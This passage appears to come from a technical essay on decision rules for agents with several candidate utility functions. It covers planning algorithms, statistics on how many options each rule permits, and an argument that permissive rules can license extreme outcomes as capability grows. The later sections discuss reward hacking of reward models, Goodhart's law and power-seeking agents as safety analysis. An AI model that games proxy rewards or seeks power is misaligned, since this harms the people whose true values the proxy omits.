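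### Backing up sets of values

With one reward function, a planner can work backwards using the Bellman equation,

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

With several, the planner stores a set of value vectors for each state, much as backward induction kept a set of plans at each node:

1. After the last step, give every state a set that contains only the zero vector.
2. For each state s and action a, pick one vector from the set of every state that a can lead to. Average these vectors using the transition probabilities, multiply by γ and add the reward vector for s and a. Do this for every combination of picks.
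3. Merge the results for all actions into one set for s.
4. Delete the vectors that the rule rejects.
5. Go back one step and repeat from 2.

Suppose the manager plans for two years without discounting. For the second year, her set is {(3, 0), (0, 3), (1, 1)}. Maximality deletes nothing from this set. Adding the first year's rewards gives six different totals, and maximality deletes only (2, 2), because (3, 3) is better. E-admissibility deletes (1, 1) straight away and ends with (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 6).

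Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Dynamic Programming and Subtree Perfectness for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Rewards*, study this recursion when actions have deterministic effects, so that step 2 only adds a reward. Their earlier condition about lotteries then requires that a rule that rejects y also reject x + y when x is added to every option. Maximality and E-admissibility both satisfy this condition, because adding the same reward to every option doesn't change how the options compare. Huntley and Troffaes also assume that the agent learns the value of its rewards only at the end. An agent that asks its designers questions along the way would need a plan for each possible answer.

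Step 2 takes a lot of computation because actions have random outcomes. If an action can lead to ten states and each has ten stored vectors, that action alone has ten billion combinations.

### Many permitted policies, few needed

The sets can also grow exponentially when transitions are deterministic. Suppose there are T steps, numbered from 0, and step t offers a reward of (2ᵗ, 0) or (0, 2ᵗ). Each sequence of choices gives a different first total n, a whole number from 0 to 2ᵀ − 1, and a second total of 2ᵀ − 1 − n. A higher first total always means a lower second one, so maximality permits all 2ᵀ deterministic policies. E-admissibility permits them all too, because they tie under equal weights. With 20 steps, that is 1,048,576 policies.

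Two policies are enough to cover every weighting of the objectives. "Always take the first option" is best when the first objective has a weight of at least one half, and "always take the second" is best otherwise. A planner that stores only a convex coverage set therefore keeps two vectors at every step.

A small change in the rewards breaks the tie and separates the two rules. Suppose the second option at step t is worth (0, 2ᵗ + 0.01) instead. The extra amounts add up to at most 0.2 over 20 steps, too little to make one policy dominate another, so maximality still permits all 1,048,576. But the weight on the first objective at which the two options tie now differs from step to step. As the weight rises, the best policy switches from the second option to the first at one step after another, starting with the step that has the largest rewards. Only 21 deterministic policies are best at some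 weight, and these are the ones that E-admissibility permits.

Maximality is also harder to check when the agent may not randomise. Suppose the manager can accept (41.5, 41.5) outright or go through five steps that offer 6, 10, 15, 22 and 31 units, each of which she can add to either total. The steps offer 84 units in all, so a sequence dominates the outright offer only if it splits them 42 to 42. No combination of the five numbers adds up to 42, so the offer is maximal. An offer of (42.5, 40.5) would be dominated, because 6 + 15 + 22 = 43. Finding such combinations is the subset-sum problem, for which no known method is fast on every long list of large numbers. Showing that neither offer is E-admissible takes no search. Under any weights, putting all the units into whichever total has the larger weight is worth at least 42, while each offer is worth 41.5 at equal weights and falls further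 behind at other weights. E-admissibility is therefore easier to check than maximality for these policies, although it was harder for a short list of options, where it needed linear programs and maximality needed only simple comparisons.

### Testing one policy and finding them all

We can test whether a policy is E-admissible without comparing it with every other policy, because a policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. For a fixed policy, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards, as Oh and Kim (2012) show in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. With 64 states and 5 actions, a linear program with 320 such inequalities, plus those that define R, either finds a reward function in R for which the policy is optimal or shows that none exists.

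Listing all the nondominated policies takes much longer. Regan and Boutilier list them to minimise regret. A policy's regret under a reward function is the gap between its value and the value of the best policy for that function, and they look for the policy whose largest regret over R is smallest. Computing this policy is NP-hard in general, but the best policy for each reward function is always nondominated, so having the list makes the problem easier. They prefer minimising regret to planning for the worst-case reward, which they consider too conservative.

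Their algorithm, πWitness, builds the list as follows:

1. Choose any reward function in R, find an optimal policy for it, and put that policy on the list.
2. Take a policy from the list. For each state and action, consider taking that action once in that state and following the policy afterwards.
3. Use a linear program to look for a reward function in R under which this small change beats every policy on the list.
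4. If there is one, find an optimal policy for that reward function, add it to the list, and repeat step 3.
5. Stop when no change to any policy on the list beats the whole list.

Suppose an unlisted policy is better than every listed policy under some reward function r. Then the best listed policy for r is not optimal, so some small change improves it, and step 3 will find r or another such function.

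This argument does not cover policies that are optimal only when tied with others. On the 20-step problem with exact ties, πWitness would stop after two policies, although all 1,048,576 are nondominated by Regan and Boutilier's definition. Their theorem that πWitness finds the full set is therefore true only up to ties. The output is a convex coverage set, which is all they need to compute regret. It is also the more practical target, because *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that the convex hull and the Pareto front are often infinite when policies can be stochastic.

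### Problem sizes and run times

Regan and Boutilier tested πWitness on random problems. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11 and the time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. The number of reward parameters mattered far more. These are averages over 20 problems with 64 states:

| Reward parameters | Policies found | Time |
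|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The results varied widely, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the mean in the last row. There are also fewer trade-offs than parameters. Each yes-or-no attribute has two parameters, one for "yes" and one for "no", but only the difference between them affects which policy is best. So the last row has four independent quantities, and multiplying all four by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy.

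Oh and Kim's algorithm is faster than πWitness. It divides R into regions, in each of which a single policy is optimal. The inequalities above give the borders of a region, and crossing a border leads to a reward function with a different optimal policy. The running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, whereas the linear programs in πWitness get larger as its list of policies grows. Problems with 64 states and four reward parameters had about 10,700 such policies on average. An approximate version of the algorithm used about 840 of them and came within 1% of the smallest possible regret in 33 seconds.

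A short list of policies is often good enough. If, for every reward function in R, the list contains a policy within ε of optimal, then a policy chosen using the list has a maximum regret within 2ε of the smallest possible. In Regan and Boutilier's problems with 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the error in the computed regret below 2%. Generating them took just under two hours.

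πWitness gives no estimate of ε. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, added one in 2011. Within the region where a listed policy is the best on the list, its shortfall from the true optimum is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner of that region. Their new algorithm solves the process at every corner and adds the policy that reduces the largest shortfall.

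They tested the method on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The model has 3,012 combinations of state and action and 12 reward parameters. They kept fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies in memory and asked a simulated caregiver questions of the form "is this reward at least b?" Each answer shrank R and made some stored policies dominated, which freed space for new ones. About 60 questions were enough to find the optimal policy. When they never updated the stored policies, the bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its starting value.

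### Methods from 2024 to 2026

Li and colleagues find the exact Pareto front by moving along it from corner to corner. They prove that, except for a set of transition probabilities and rewards of measure zero, neighbouring corners are deterministic policies that differ in only one state. The 20-step problem with ties is an exception because its two corners differ at every step. Their algorithm finds a first corner by solving the process once with any positive weights. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from that corner in one state, and drops any that another dominates. From the rest, it computes the faces of the polytope that meet at the corner and keeps each face whose policies are all optimal for some strictly positive weighting. It adds the corners of those faces to a queue and repeats these steps for each one until the queue is empty.

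The faces are useful because they show which policies the agent may randomise between. With two objectives, they are lines between adjacent corners. With three or more, Li and colleagues point out that the faces are not obvious from the corners, and that earlier methods for finding corners did not identify the faces. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends this geometry to agents that minimise average cost per step instead of a discounted total. There too, planning over all policies is a linear program with several objectives, and the front is a continuous surface made of flat pieces.

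Exact methods still visit every corner of the front. With 64 states and 5 actions, each corner has 256 neighbours, so a front with 10,700 corners would need about 2.7 million evaluations. That is manageable, but the number of corners can grow steeply with the number of objectives, and the methods also require every transition probability. A robot with a hundred on-off sensors could be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, which is too many to list.

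For large problems, researchers use approximations. The simplest is to solve the process for each weighting on a grid. With steps of 0.1, this takes 11 solutions for two objectives, 286 for four and 19,448 for eight, and the grid can still miss a policy that is best only within a narrow range of weights. Another approach trains a single neural network that takes the weights as an input, as in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026). If training succeeds, a designer who enters fixed weights gets a policy that is optimal for them. Those weights are then the witness for every step, so the agent avoids the kind of loss the manager suffered when she chose year by year.

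But training rarely gives an exactly optimal policy, and when a problem is too large to list, nobody can run the linear program that checks for a witness. Li and colleagues note that the results of approximate methods are hard to evaluate against the true front. A designer can measure how well the network does on the weights she tries, but can't rule out a much better policy for weights she hasn't tried.

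## How many options each rule permits as the menu grows

Maximality and E-admissibility both permitted more than a million policies in the 20-step planning problem, but on other large menus they permit only a few options. The number depends mostly on how the options' values are spread.

On a fixed scale, all three rules keep a rejected option rejected when the menu grows (condition alpha), so only new options can enlarge the permitted set. A new option can also displace all the others. If the hospital manager gains a programme worth (2, 2), its lowest value is above the highest value of f, g and h, so all three rules permit only the new programme.

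### Counting maximal options

Suppose d utility functions evaluate a menu of n options, and every value is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Let M(n, d) be the expected number of maximal options. With one utility function, only the best option is maximal, so M(n, 1) = 1.

With more utilities, consider the option that comes last under utility d. It can't dominate any other option, so the other n − 1 options include M(n − 1, d) maximal ones on average. All of them beat it under utility d, so it is maximal only if none of them also beats it under all the remaining d − 1 utilities. Its values under those utilities have nothing to do with its coming last under d, so the chance of this is M(n, d − 1)/n. Therefore

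M(n, d) = M(n − 1, d) + M(n, d − 1)/n.

Jon Bentley, H. T. Kung and two co-authors published this recurrence in 1978. It depends only on how each utility orders the options, so it holds for any continuous distributions if the values are independent. For two utilities it gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about ln n + 0.58.

| Utilities | Maximal among 1,000 | Share | Maximal among 1,000,000 | Share |
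|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.75% | 14.4 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 29 | 2.9% | 104 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 157 | 16% | 1,880 | 0.19% |
| 10 | 765 | 77% | 103,000 | 10% |

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the growth rate for n options and a fixed number d of utilities as (ln n)^(d−1)/(d − 1)!. This formula is a little low for menus of ordinary size. For 1,000 options and three utilities, it gives 24 instead of 29.

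The recurrence also shows how many options are permitted on arrival but ruled out later. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) treats arrival time as an extra coordinate. An option is permitted on arrival unless an earlier one dominates it, so arriving early works like one more utility, and the expected number of options ever permitted is M(n, d + 1). If the manager has two utilities and receives 1,000 programmes one at a time, on average about 29 are permitted on arrival and 7.5 are still permitted at the end.

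A new option rarely displaces all the others. With d utilities, the k-th option does so only if it is best under every one, which has probability 1/k^d. With two utilities, this happens 0.64 times on average as the menu grows from one option to 1,000, usually near the start. With ten, it happens about once in a thousand such menus.

### E-admissibility and interval dominance with two utilities

The counts for the other two rules depend on how the values are distributed, so suppose each value is uniform between 0 and 1 and U contains every weighted mix of u₁ and u₂. If we plot each option as a point (u₁, u₂), the E-admissible options are the corners of the convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains all the points) that face the ideal point (1, 1).

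Rényi and Sulanke (1963), in *Über die konvexe Hülle von n zufällig gewählten Punkten*, worked out how many corners such a hull has. Their paper is available in English as *Random convex polygons I* (2019). Two options are joined by an edge of the hull if all the others lie on one side of the line through them. Near the ideal point, such a line cuts off a triangle with legs a and b and area t = ab/2. The two options tie when one unit of u₁ is worth b/a units of u₂. Let r = ln(b/a), the logarithm of this exchange rate. From their formula for random pairs of points, the probability density of t and r is 2t/3. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the other n − 2 options all miss the triangle with probability (1 − t)^(n−2), so the expected number of edges is

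n(n − 1)/2 × ∫∫ (2t/3)(1 − t)^(n−2) dt dr.

The integral of t(1 − t)^(n−2) from 0 to 1 is 1/(n(n − 1)), which leaves one third of an edge for each unit of r. The triangle typically has an area of about 1/n and has to fit inside the unit square, so r runs from roughly −ln n to ln n. This gives (2/3) ln n edges, plus a constant that comes from Rényi and Sulanke's full formula for a square. There is one more corner than there are edges, so the number of corners is about (2/3) ln n + 0.92, or 5.5 for 1,000 options.

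Buchta (2012), in *On the boundary structure of the convex hull of random points*, gives an exact result for a similar menu. Suppose the screening programme f = (1, 0) and the ward g = (0, 1) are always available, and n other programmes are placed uniformly at random in the triangle between f, g and (1, 1). E-admissibility permits f, g and, on average, (2/3)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) + 1/3 of the others. With 1,000 other programmes, it permits an average of 5.3 of them, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

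Interval dominance rejects an option only if both its values are below the highest of the options' lowest values, which we write as 1 − s. An option's lowest value exceeds 1 − s with probability s², so with n options the average of s is about √π/(2√n). The rule permits a share of about 2s of the options, which averages about √(πn) options, or 1.77 times the square root of n. A more exact calculation subtracts one from this.

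| Options | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1 | 14.4 | 1,771 |

Under every rule, the number of permitted options rises while their share of the menu falls towards zero. Going from a thousand options to a million nearly doubles the number of maximal options and divides their share by about 500. Troffaes calls the set that interval dominance leaves "arguably too large", and here it goes from about 3 times the size of the maximal set to over 120 times as the menu grows. The counts for interval dominance hold only for the utility scale used here, because adding 1 to every value of u₂ would make the rule permit the whole menu.

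If U contains only u₁ and u₂ and none of their mixes, E-admissibility permits at most two options, however many there are.

The number of options that E-admissibility permits also depends on how the values are distributed, even if they are independent. If they are normally distributed, Rényi and Sulanke's result for the whole hull implies that the number of E-admissible options grows only as half the square root of 2π ln n, or roughly four out of 1,000. *Evolutionarily stable strategies of random games, and the vertices of random polygons* (2008) covers distributions in which extreme values are more common. The hull then tends towards having only four corners, so E-admissibility eventually permits just two options, the favourites of u₁ and u₂. Maximality still permits 7.5 out of 1,000 in all these cases.

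### Many utilities

One option beats another under all d utilities with probability 1/2^d. Among n options, the expected number of pairs in which one dominates the other is therefore n(n − 1)/2^d, as Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Gaussian to stable and back*. For 1,000 options and 20 utilities that is 0.95, so on average fewer than one option is dominated. With 30 utilities, the chance that maximality rejects any of the 1,000 options is below one in a thousand.

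*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) shows that as the number of options n grows, the permitted share tends to zero if the number of utilities grows more slowly than ln n, and to one if it grows faster. For 1,000 options, ln n is 6.9, and the recurrence gives a share of 40% with seven utilities and 54% with eight. Some options are still rejected until the number of utilities passes about 2.885 ln n, Ilienko and Jin's threshold for dominated options to disappear. Just below this threshold, almost every rejected option is dominated by only one other option, and removing that option would make it permissible again.

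Bhattacharjee and colleagues study how the number of dominated options varies across random menus. For most numbers of utilities below the threshold, the count follows a bell curve. But when the number of utilities is between about 2.32 and 2.46 times ln n, rare options that dominate unusually many others make counts far above average more likely than under a bell curve.

E-admissible options are harder to count when there are many utilities. Ilienko and Jin think it plausible that similar thresholds exist for the corners of a convex hull. Until someone proves this, we can't infer that E-admissibility permits every option just because maximality does.

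Ties also make maximality more permissive. Suppose the hospital board only marks each programme pass or fail on each utility, and the two marks are equally likely. A programme is then strictly dominated only if it fails on every utility and another programme passes on every one. With two utilities and a long menu, maximality permits three quarters of the programmes, and this share does not fall as the menu grows. The version based on weak dominance permits only the quarter that pass on both.

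### Values that agree or conflict

A manager's utilities are unlikely to be independent. Staff shortages lower both a programme's patient numbers and its quality, while a limited budget forces a trade-off between them.

Suppose first that she narrows the weight on u₁ to between 0.25 and 0.75. The two extreme mixes then have a correlation of 0.6. One unit of u₁ is worth between a third of a unit and three units of u₂, so r runs from −ln 3 to ln 3, a length of 2.2. At a third of an edge per unit of r, that gives 0.73 edges, and E-admissibility permits 1.7 options on average. Similar calculations for large menus give 1.9 for maximality and 3 for interval dominance. None of these averages grows with the menu. New options still replace the old leaders, but they no longer add to their number on average. A modest limit on the exchange rate therefore does more to keep the permitted set small than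 switching from maximality to E-admissibility.

Suppose instead that a budget keeps u₁ + u₂ at or below 1 and the options are spread evenly over the resulting triangle. A random rival dominates an option that falls short of the budget line by s with probability s², so an option within about 1/√n of the line has a good chance of being maximal. The expected number of maximal options is about √(πn) − 1, which is 55 for 1,000 options. According to Rényi and Sulanke, the convex hull of n random points in a triangle has about 2(ln n + 0.58) edges on average, which is 15 for 1,000 options. By symmetry, a third of these edges face the budget line. Those 5 edges join 6 options, which are the ones E-admissibility permits.

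| How the values of 1,000 options are related | Correlation | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the weight on u₁ between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Independent, with any weight | 0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| u₁ + u₂ at most 1 | −0.5 | 6.0 | 55 |
| u₁ + u₂ exactly 1 | −1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under a budget, options also keep their permission more often. By the formula in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, about 105 of the 1,000 options would be permitted when added to the menu, and roughly half of those would still be permitted once all 1,000 had been added, compared with a quarter when the values are independent. The paper also finds that with d utilities, the number of options ever permitted grows as n^(1−1/d), much faster than a power of ln n.

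In the last row every option uses the whole budget, so they all tie under equal weights and are all permitted, as in the 20-step problem. Every option can be permitted even without ties. If the options lie on a curve that bulges outwards, such as u₁² + u₂² = 1 with both values positive, each is the unique best under some mix, so the permitted share stays at 100% however long the menu gets. Real menus may often be close to this case, because people tend to drop plainly inferior proposals before anyone has to choose. If the hospital's departments do this thoroughly, every programme the manager sees is maximal.

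The correlations in the table are only a rough guide, since what matters is how the options are spread near the best available trade-offs.

### How far apart the permitted options lie

The number of permitted options doesn't measure how much they differ. A thousand programmes with u₁ between 0.499 and 0.501 and u₂ = 1 − u₁ are all permitted, but it hardly matters which one the manager picks. Adding near-copies of a permitted programme can raise the count without giving her any real choice. Conversely, a menu may have only two permitted options that differ greatly.

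A longer menu doesn't necessarily bring a permitted option's values under different utility functions closer together. When the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, all three rules permit the option that u₁ ranks first, because no other option is better under u₁. Its value under u₁ averages about 0.999 with 1,000 options and 0.999999 with a million. Its value under u₂ averages 0.5 on both menus, because u₁'s ranking carries no information about u₂.

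## Whether permissive rules allow extreme options as capability grows

In the random menus above, every value lay between 0 and 1, however long the menu became. But a more capable agent gains more options and can also bring about outcomes further from the present state. An outcome that one utility ranks first may then be very bad under another.

### A disc of reachable outcomes

Suppose the hospital manager can change the hospital in two respects. Each possible outcome is a point on a plane, with the hospital as it now stands at the centre, and she can reach every point within a distance k. The reachable outcomes form a disc, and k measures her capability. Each of her utilities gives the status quo the value 0 and rises fastest in one direction, its gradient, by 1 for each unit of distance. The gradients of u₁ and u₂ are 120 degrees apart, so the two utilities conflict without being opposites.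 If θ is the angle from u₁'s gradient towards u₂'s, an outcome on the rim is worth

(k cos θ, k cos(θ − 120°)).

Let U contain every weighted mix of u₁ and u₂. The gradient of a mix points between the gradients of u₁ and u₂, and the best reachable outcome under that mix is the rim point in the same direction. E-admissibility therefore permits the arc from 0 to 120 degrees, which is a third of the rim. Maximality permits the same arc because the disc, like a menu with every lottery, contains the average of any two of its outcomes. Both utilities gain 0.5k in the middle of the arc, while at either end one gains k and the other loses 0.5k.

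Interval dominance permits much more. The highest worst-case value of any outcome is 0.5k, in the middle of the arc, so the rule permits every outcome worth at least 0.5k under at least one of the utilities. Those outcomes cover two thirds of the rim, from −60 to 180 degrees, and 39% of the disc's area. The outcome at −60 degrees is worth 0.5k under u₁ and −k under u₂, the lowest u₂ value within reach. The rule permits it even though the outcome at 0 degrees is better under both utilities.

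| Reach k | Share of directions, E-admissibility and maximality | Largest loss to one utility | Share of directions, interval dominance | Largest loss to one utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 5 | 2/3 | 10 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 50 | 2/3 | 100 |

The permitted shares stay fixed because multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change how any two options compare. The possible harm, however, grows in proportion to k, so a small permitted share is no evidence that the permitted options are safe.

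All three rules also forbid the manager from leaving the hospital as it is, because the middle of the arc is better under both utilities. Maximality and E-admissibility reject every outcome inside the rim, so if her reach increases at all, they reject every outcome that was available before. Interval dominance also rejects all the earlier outcomes once her reach more than doubles.

The harm depends on how sharply the utilities conflict. When their gradients are at most 90 degrees apart, maximality and E-admissibility permit nothing that is worse than the status quo under either utility. At 150 degrees, the largest loss they permit is 0.87k. Interval dominance permits losses once the angle exceeds 60 degrees, and at 90 degrees it permits a loss of 0.71k.

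### A frontier where the stricter rule permits only extremes

The disc offers good compromises, but a hospital that splits its staff between two specialities may do neither well. Suppose the options lie on the curve

√x + √y = 1,

where x is the value under u₁ and y the value under u₂, and the manager may not use lotteries. The corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the even compromise is only (0.25, 0.25).

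Squaring both sides gives x + y = 1 − 2√(xy), so x + y is below 1 everywhere except at the corners. Under a mix with weight w on u₁, the better corner is worth the larger of w and 1 − w, and every option between the corners is worth less than that, so E-admissibility permits only the two corners. Maximality permits the whole curve, because a higher x always means a lower y.

Suppose the status quo is worth (0.2, 0.2). The options with x between 0.2 and about 0.31 improve on it under both utilities. E-admissibility, the stricter rule, rejects all of them and leaves the manager only the two corners, each of which reduces one of her utilities from 0.2 to 0.

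The same can happen in the disc. If U contains u₁ and u₂ but none of their mixes, E-admissibility permits only the two ends of the arc, each of which lowers one of the two utilities by 0.5k. Maximality also permits everything between them.

Maximality also permits the corners, so it isn't safe either, but it keeps the compromise available for a later step to select. If the manager may toss a coin between the corners, the toss is worth (0.5, 0.5), and maximality rejects the compromise. The hospital then ends up at a corner whichever way the coin lands.

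### The argument that permissive rules license extremes

These examples suggest an argument against giving a capable agent a permissive rule:

1. The utilities in U conflict.
2. Greater capability brings options that are much better under one utility and much worse under another.
3. The rule does not reject those options.
4. The agent may take any option that the rule permits.
5. A large enough loss under one utility is unacceptable, whatever the others gain.

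It follows that a sufficiently capable agent may do something unacceptable without breaking its rule.

Premise 1 is true of any set of utilities that needs a permissive rule, though in the disc example a mild conflict does no harm. Premise 2 depends on which abilities the agent acquires. If the disc becomes an ellipse that stretches at least 1.73 times as far in the direction that raises both utilities as at right angles to it, no option that maximality or E-admissibility permits is worse than the status quo under either utility. Expanding the agent's options is dangerous when they expand fastest in directions where the utilities disagree.

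For E-admissibility, premise 3 requires some utility in U to rank the extreme option first. If people would abhor that option, the utility must contain a serious error. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point about agents in general. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to disempower humanity. It would have to count disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or value some achievable goal so highly that the gain outweighs it. An agent with one utility is dangerous in this way only if that utility has the error, whereas E-admissibility can permit the option because of an error in just one of the utilities in U.

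Premise 5 conflicts with the way designers are supposed to build U. If no gain in patient numbers could justify a loss of 50 in quality, then u₁, which ignores quality, never described values the manager left open and does not belong in U. She may have included it because it ranked small changes sensibly. In that case, the earlier worry about judging exchange rates on familiar outcomes applies to the utilities themselves. This is the most damaging version of the argument, because nobody can check the utilities on outcomes that nobody can yet produce.

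However, the argument doesn't favour a single utility. An agent with only u₁ would have to take the outcome that lowers u₂ by 0.5k, whereas the utility set only permits this choice.

### Selecting among the permitted options

One reply is that people would not use the rule as premise 4 describes, because they would make the final choice in a later step. Wang notes that engineers usually use Pareto optimisation as an early or intermediate step. In the liver allocation study Wang discusses, researchers simulated hundreds of policies, identified the dominated ones, and left the choice among the others to policymakers.

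This works if the people choosing have enough time and can foresee the consequences, and if the permitted set contains an acceptable option. In the disc, the half of the permitted arc from 30 to 90 degrees leaves neither utility below the status quo. On the inward-bending curve, E-admissibility permits no such option. An agent that makes thousands of choices a day needs an automatic selector, and the safety of the whole system then depends on that selector.

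Levi's test of security is one candidate. It picks the E-admissible option whose lowest value over U is highest. In the disc, this option is the middle of the arc, where both utilities gain 0.5k, so both increase with capability.

Like Γ-maximin, the test depends on the zero points. With k = 10, adding 15 to u₂ makes the outcome at 0 degrees worth (10, 10), so the test selects it even though it lowers u₂ by 5 from the status quo. If both zero points are at the status quo, the test can't select an outcome that lowers either utility, as long as some permitted option raises both. That option's lowest value is positive, so the selected option's must be too. This holds whatever units the utilities have, so designers who want only this guarantee don't have to settle the exchange rate.

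The order of the two tests also matters. On the curve, E-admissibility has already removed every compromise, so the security test can only choose between two equally bad corners. If maximality came first, the security test would select (0.25, 0.25). Applying worst-case choice to the whole menu would select the compromise in both examples, but with the drawbacks of Γ-maximin described earlier. An agent that acted only on options better than the status quo under every utility would also avoid these losses, but would do nothing when no such option existed.

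### Narrowing the set by learning

Another reply is that U shrinks as the agent learns what people want, and the permitted set shrinks with it, as Troffaes observed. How much this helps depends on which utilities remain. In the disc, at a fixed reach k, restricting the weight on u₁ to between 0.25 and 0.75 reduces the largest loss under E-admissibility and maximality from 0.5k to 0.19k. But if k grows from 10 to 100 while the designers are learning this range, the largest loss still rises from 5 to 19.

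Narrowing the weight to between one third and two thirds removes the loss at every k. With a weight of two thirds, the best outcome is no better or worse than the status quo under u₂, and with any weight closer to one half, it is better under both utility functions. So learning has to narrow the weight to this range, after which greater capability no longer causes a loss in this model.

Learning may also move in the other direction. If the designers find that the weight on u₁ is at least two thirds, the permitted arc shrinks to the part between 0 and 30 degrees, and every outcome on it except the one at 30 degrees involves some loss in u₂. That loss is worth accepting if they are right about the weight, but if they are wrong, they have removed all the options that would have been safe. Forced choices make such mistakes more likely because, as Benavoli and colleagues identified, the learner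 treats unsettled values as errors and may settle on one weighting even though the person has not.

### Choosing mildly

The agent could also avoid pushing hard for anything by picking at random among the permitted options. If it picks a random point on the disc's permitted arc, one utility ends up below the status quo half the time, and the average loss in those cases is about 0.26k, or 26 at a reach of 100. Random picking affects only the direction of the change, because every permitted outcome lies on the rim, where the change is as large as possible.

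To limit the size, the agent has to choose options that maximality rejects. A quantiliser does this by picking at random from the best 1% of a base distribution over actions, such as what ordinary hospital managers do. An action with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution then has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. This protection fails if the base distribution already covers the extreme options. Quantilising also prevents the agent from using most of its new abilities.

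### Incomplete proxies and Goodhart's law

The licensing argument resembles older results about optimising a single incomplete objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values and limited resources to divide among them. A robot optimises a proxy utility that counts only some of the attributes. If it reaches a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it further to raise one that the proxy counts.

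They also prove that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, under two conditions. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, Goodhart's law is a theorem about fixed proxies. The conditions fail if, for instance, the omitted attribute has a tolerable minimum.

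Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Suppose no amount can fall below zero, the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and its proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As it moves resources to these two, total utility rises from 16 to a peak of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero.

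Giving the system a set of utility functions does not automatically prevent overoptimisation. Let u₁ count revenue and engagement, and let u₂ count diversity and well-being. Together they cover everything the designers care about, but E-admissibility still permits (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), because that option maximises u₁. The rule likewise permits the overoptimised option for each of the other functions in the set.

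The result is worse if no utility in U depends on well-being, because maximality and E-admissibility then require the system to let well-being fall to its minimum. For any option that keeps well-being higher, another option uses the same resources to improve the other attributes and is better under every utility in U. Leaving the weights open protects an attribute only if at least one utility in U depends on it.

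Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. First, the robot can keep every omitted attribute constant. Gains on the proxy are then real gains, but the robot has to know which attributes were omitted. Second, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this is useless, and she should switch the robot off at once, because it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy. Replacement works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world only slightly between updates. She gives it a proxy made of the attributes that matter most to her at the margin, and updates the proxy as those attributes change. This amounts to narrowing by learning. A faster robot needs more frequent corrections.

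*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on whether very large values are more common for the true goal or for the proxy's error. If they are more common for the goal, selecting options with ever higher proxy scores keeps helping. As the tail of the error becomes heavier, selection first stops helping and then reduces the expected value of the goal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how many bits of information a proxy contains about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law. In the disc example, the corresponding precaution is to cap k. None of the three rules does this, since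 each rejects staying near the centre.

Both results concern a single proxy. With several learned utilities, E-admissibility permits any option that at least one of them ranks first, so a single mistaken utility can make a harmful option permissible. If each of ten reward models has an independent 5% chance of overrating a harmful option so much that it ranks the option first, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%.

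Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that high proxy scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation pushes a language model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Superficial features then dominate the score. Reward models trained on the same data may all overrate the same outputs. If they all prefer a harmful output to every alternative, maximality and E-admissibility require choosing it.

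### Options that keep more outcomes reachable

So far k has grown without any action by the agent, but an agent may also be able to choose how much it can reach. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, studied this for agents with one utility function. In their simplest example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser survives under four of them and dies under the other two.

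Milder agents show the same tendency. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive under two of the six orders and has an even chance under the other four. On average, it survives two thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser. This is because each outcome is equally likely to be chosen when we average over the orders, and two of the three outcomes involve surviving. The same argument applies to an agent that has a set of utility functions and picks at random from its permitted options, if we reorder the outcomes in every function at once.

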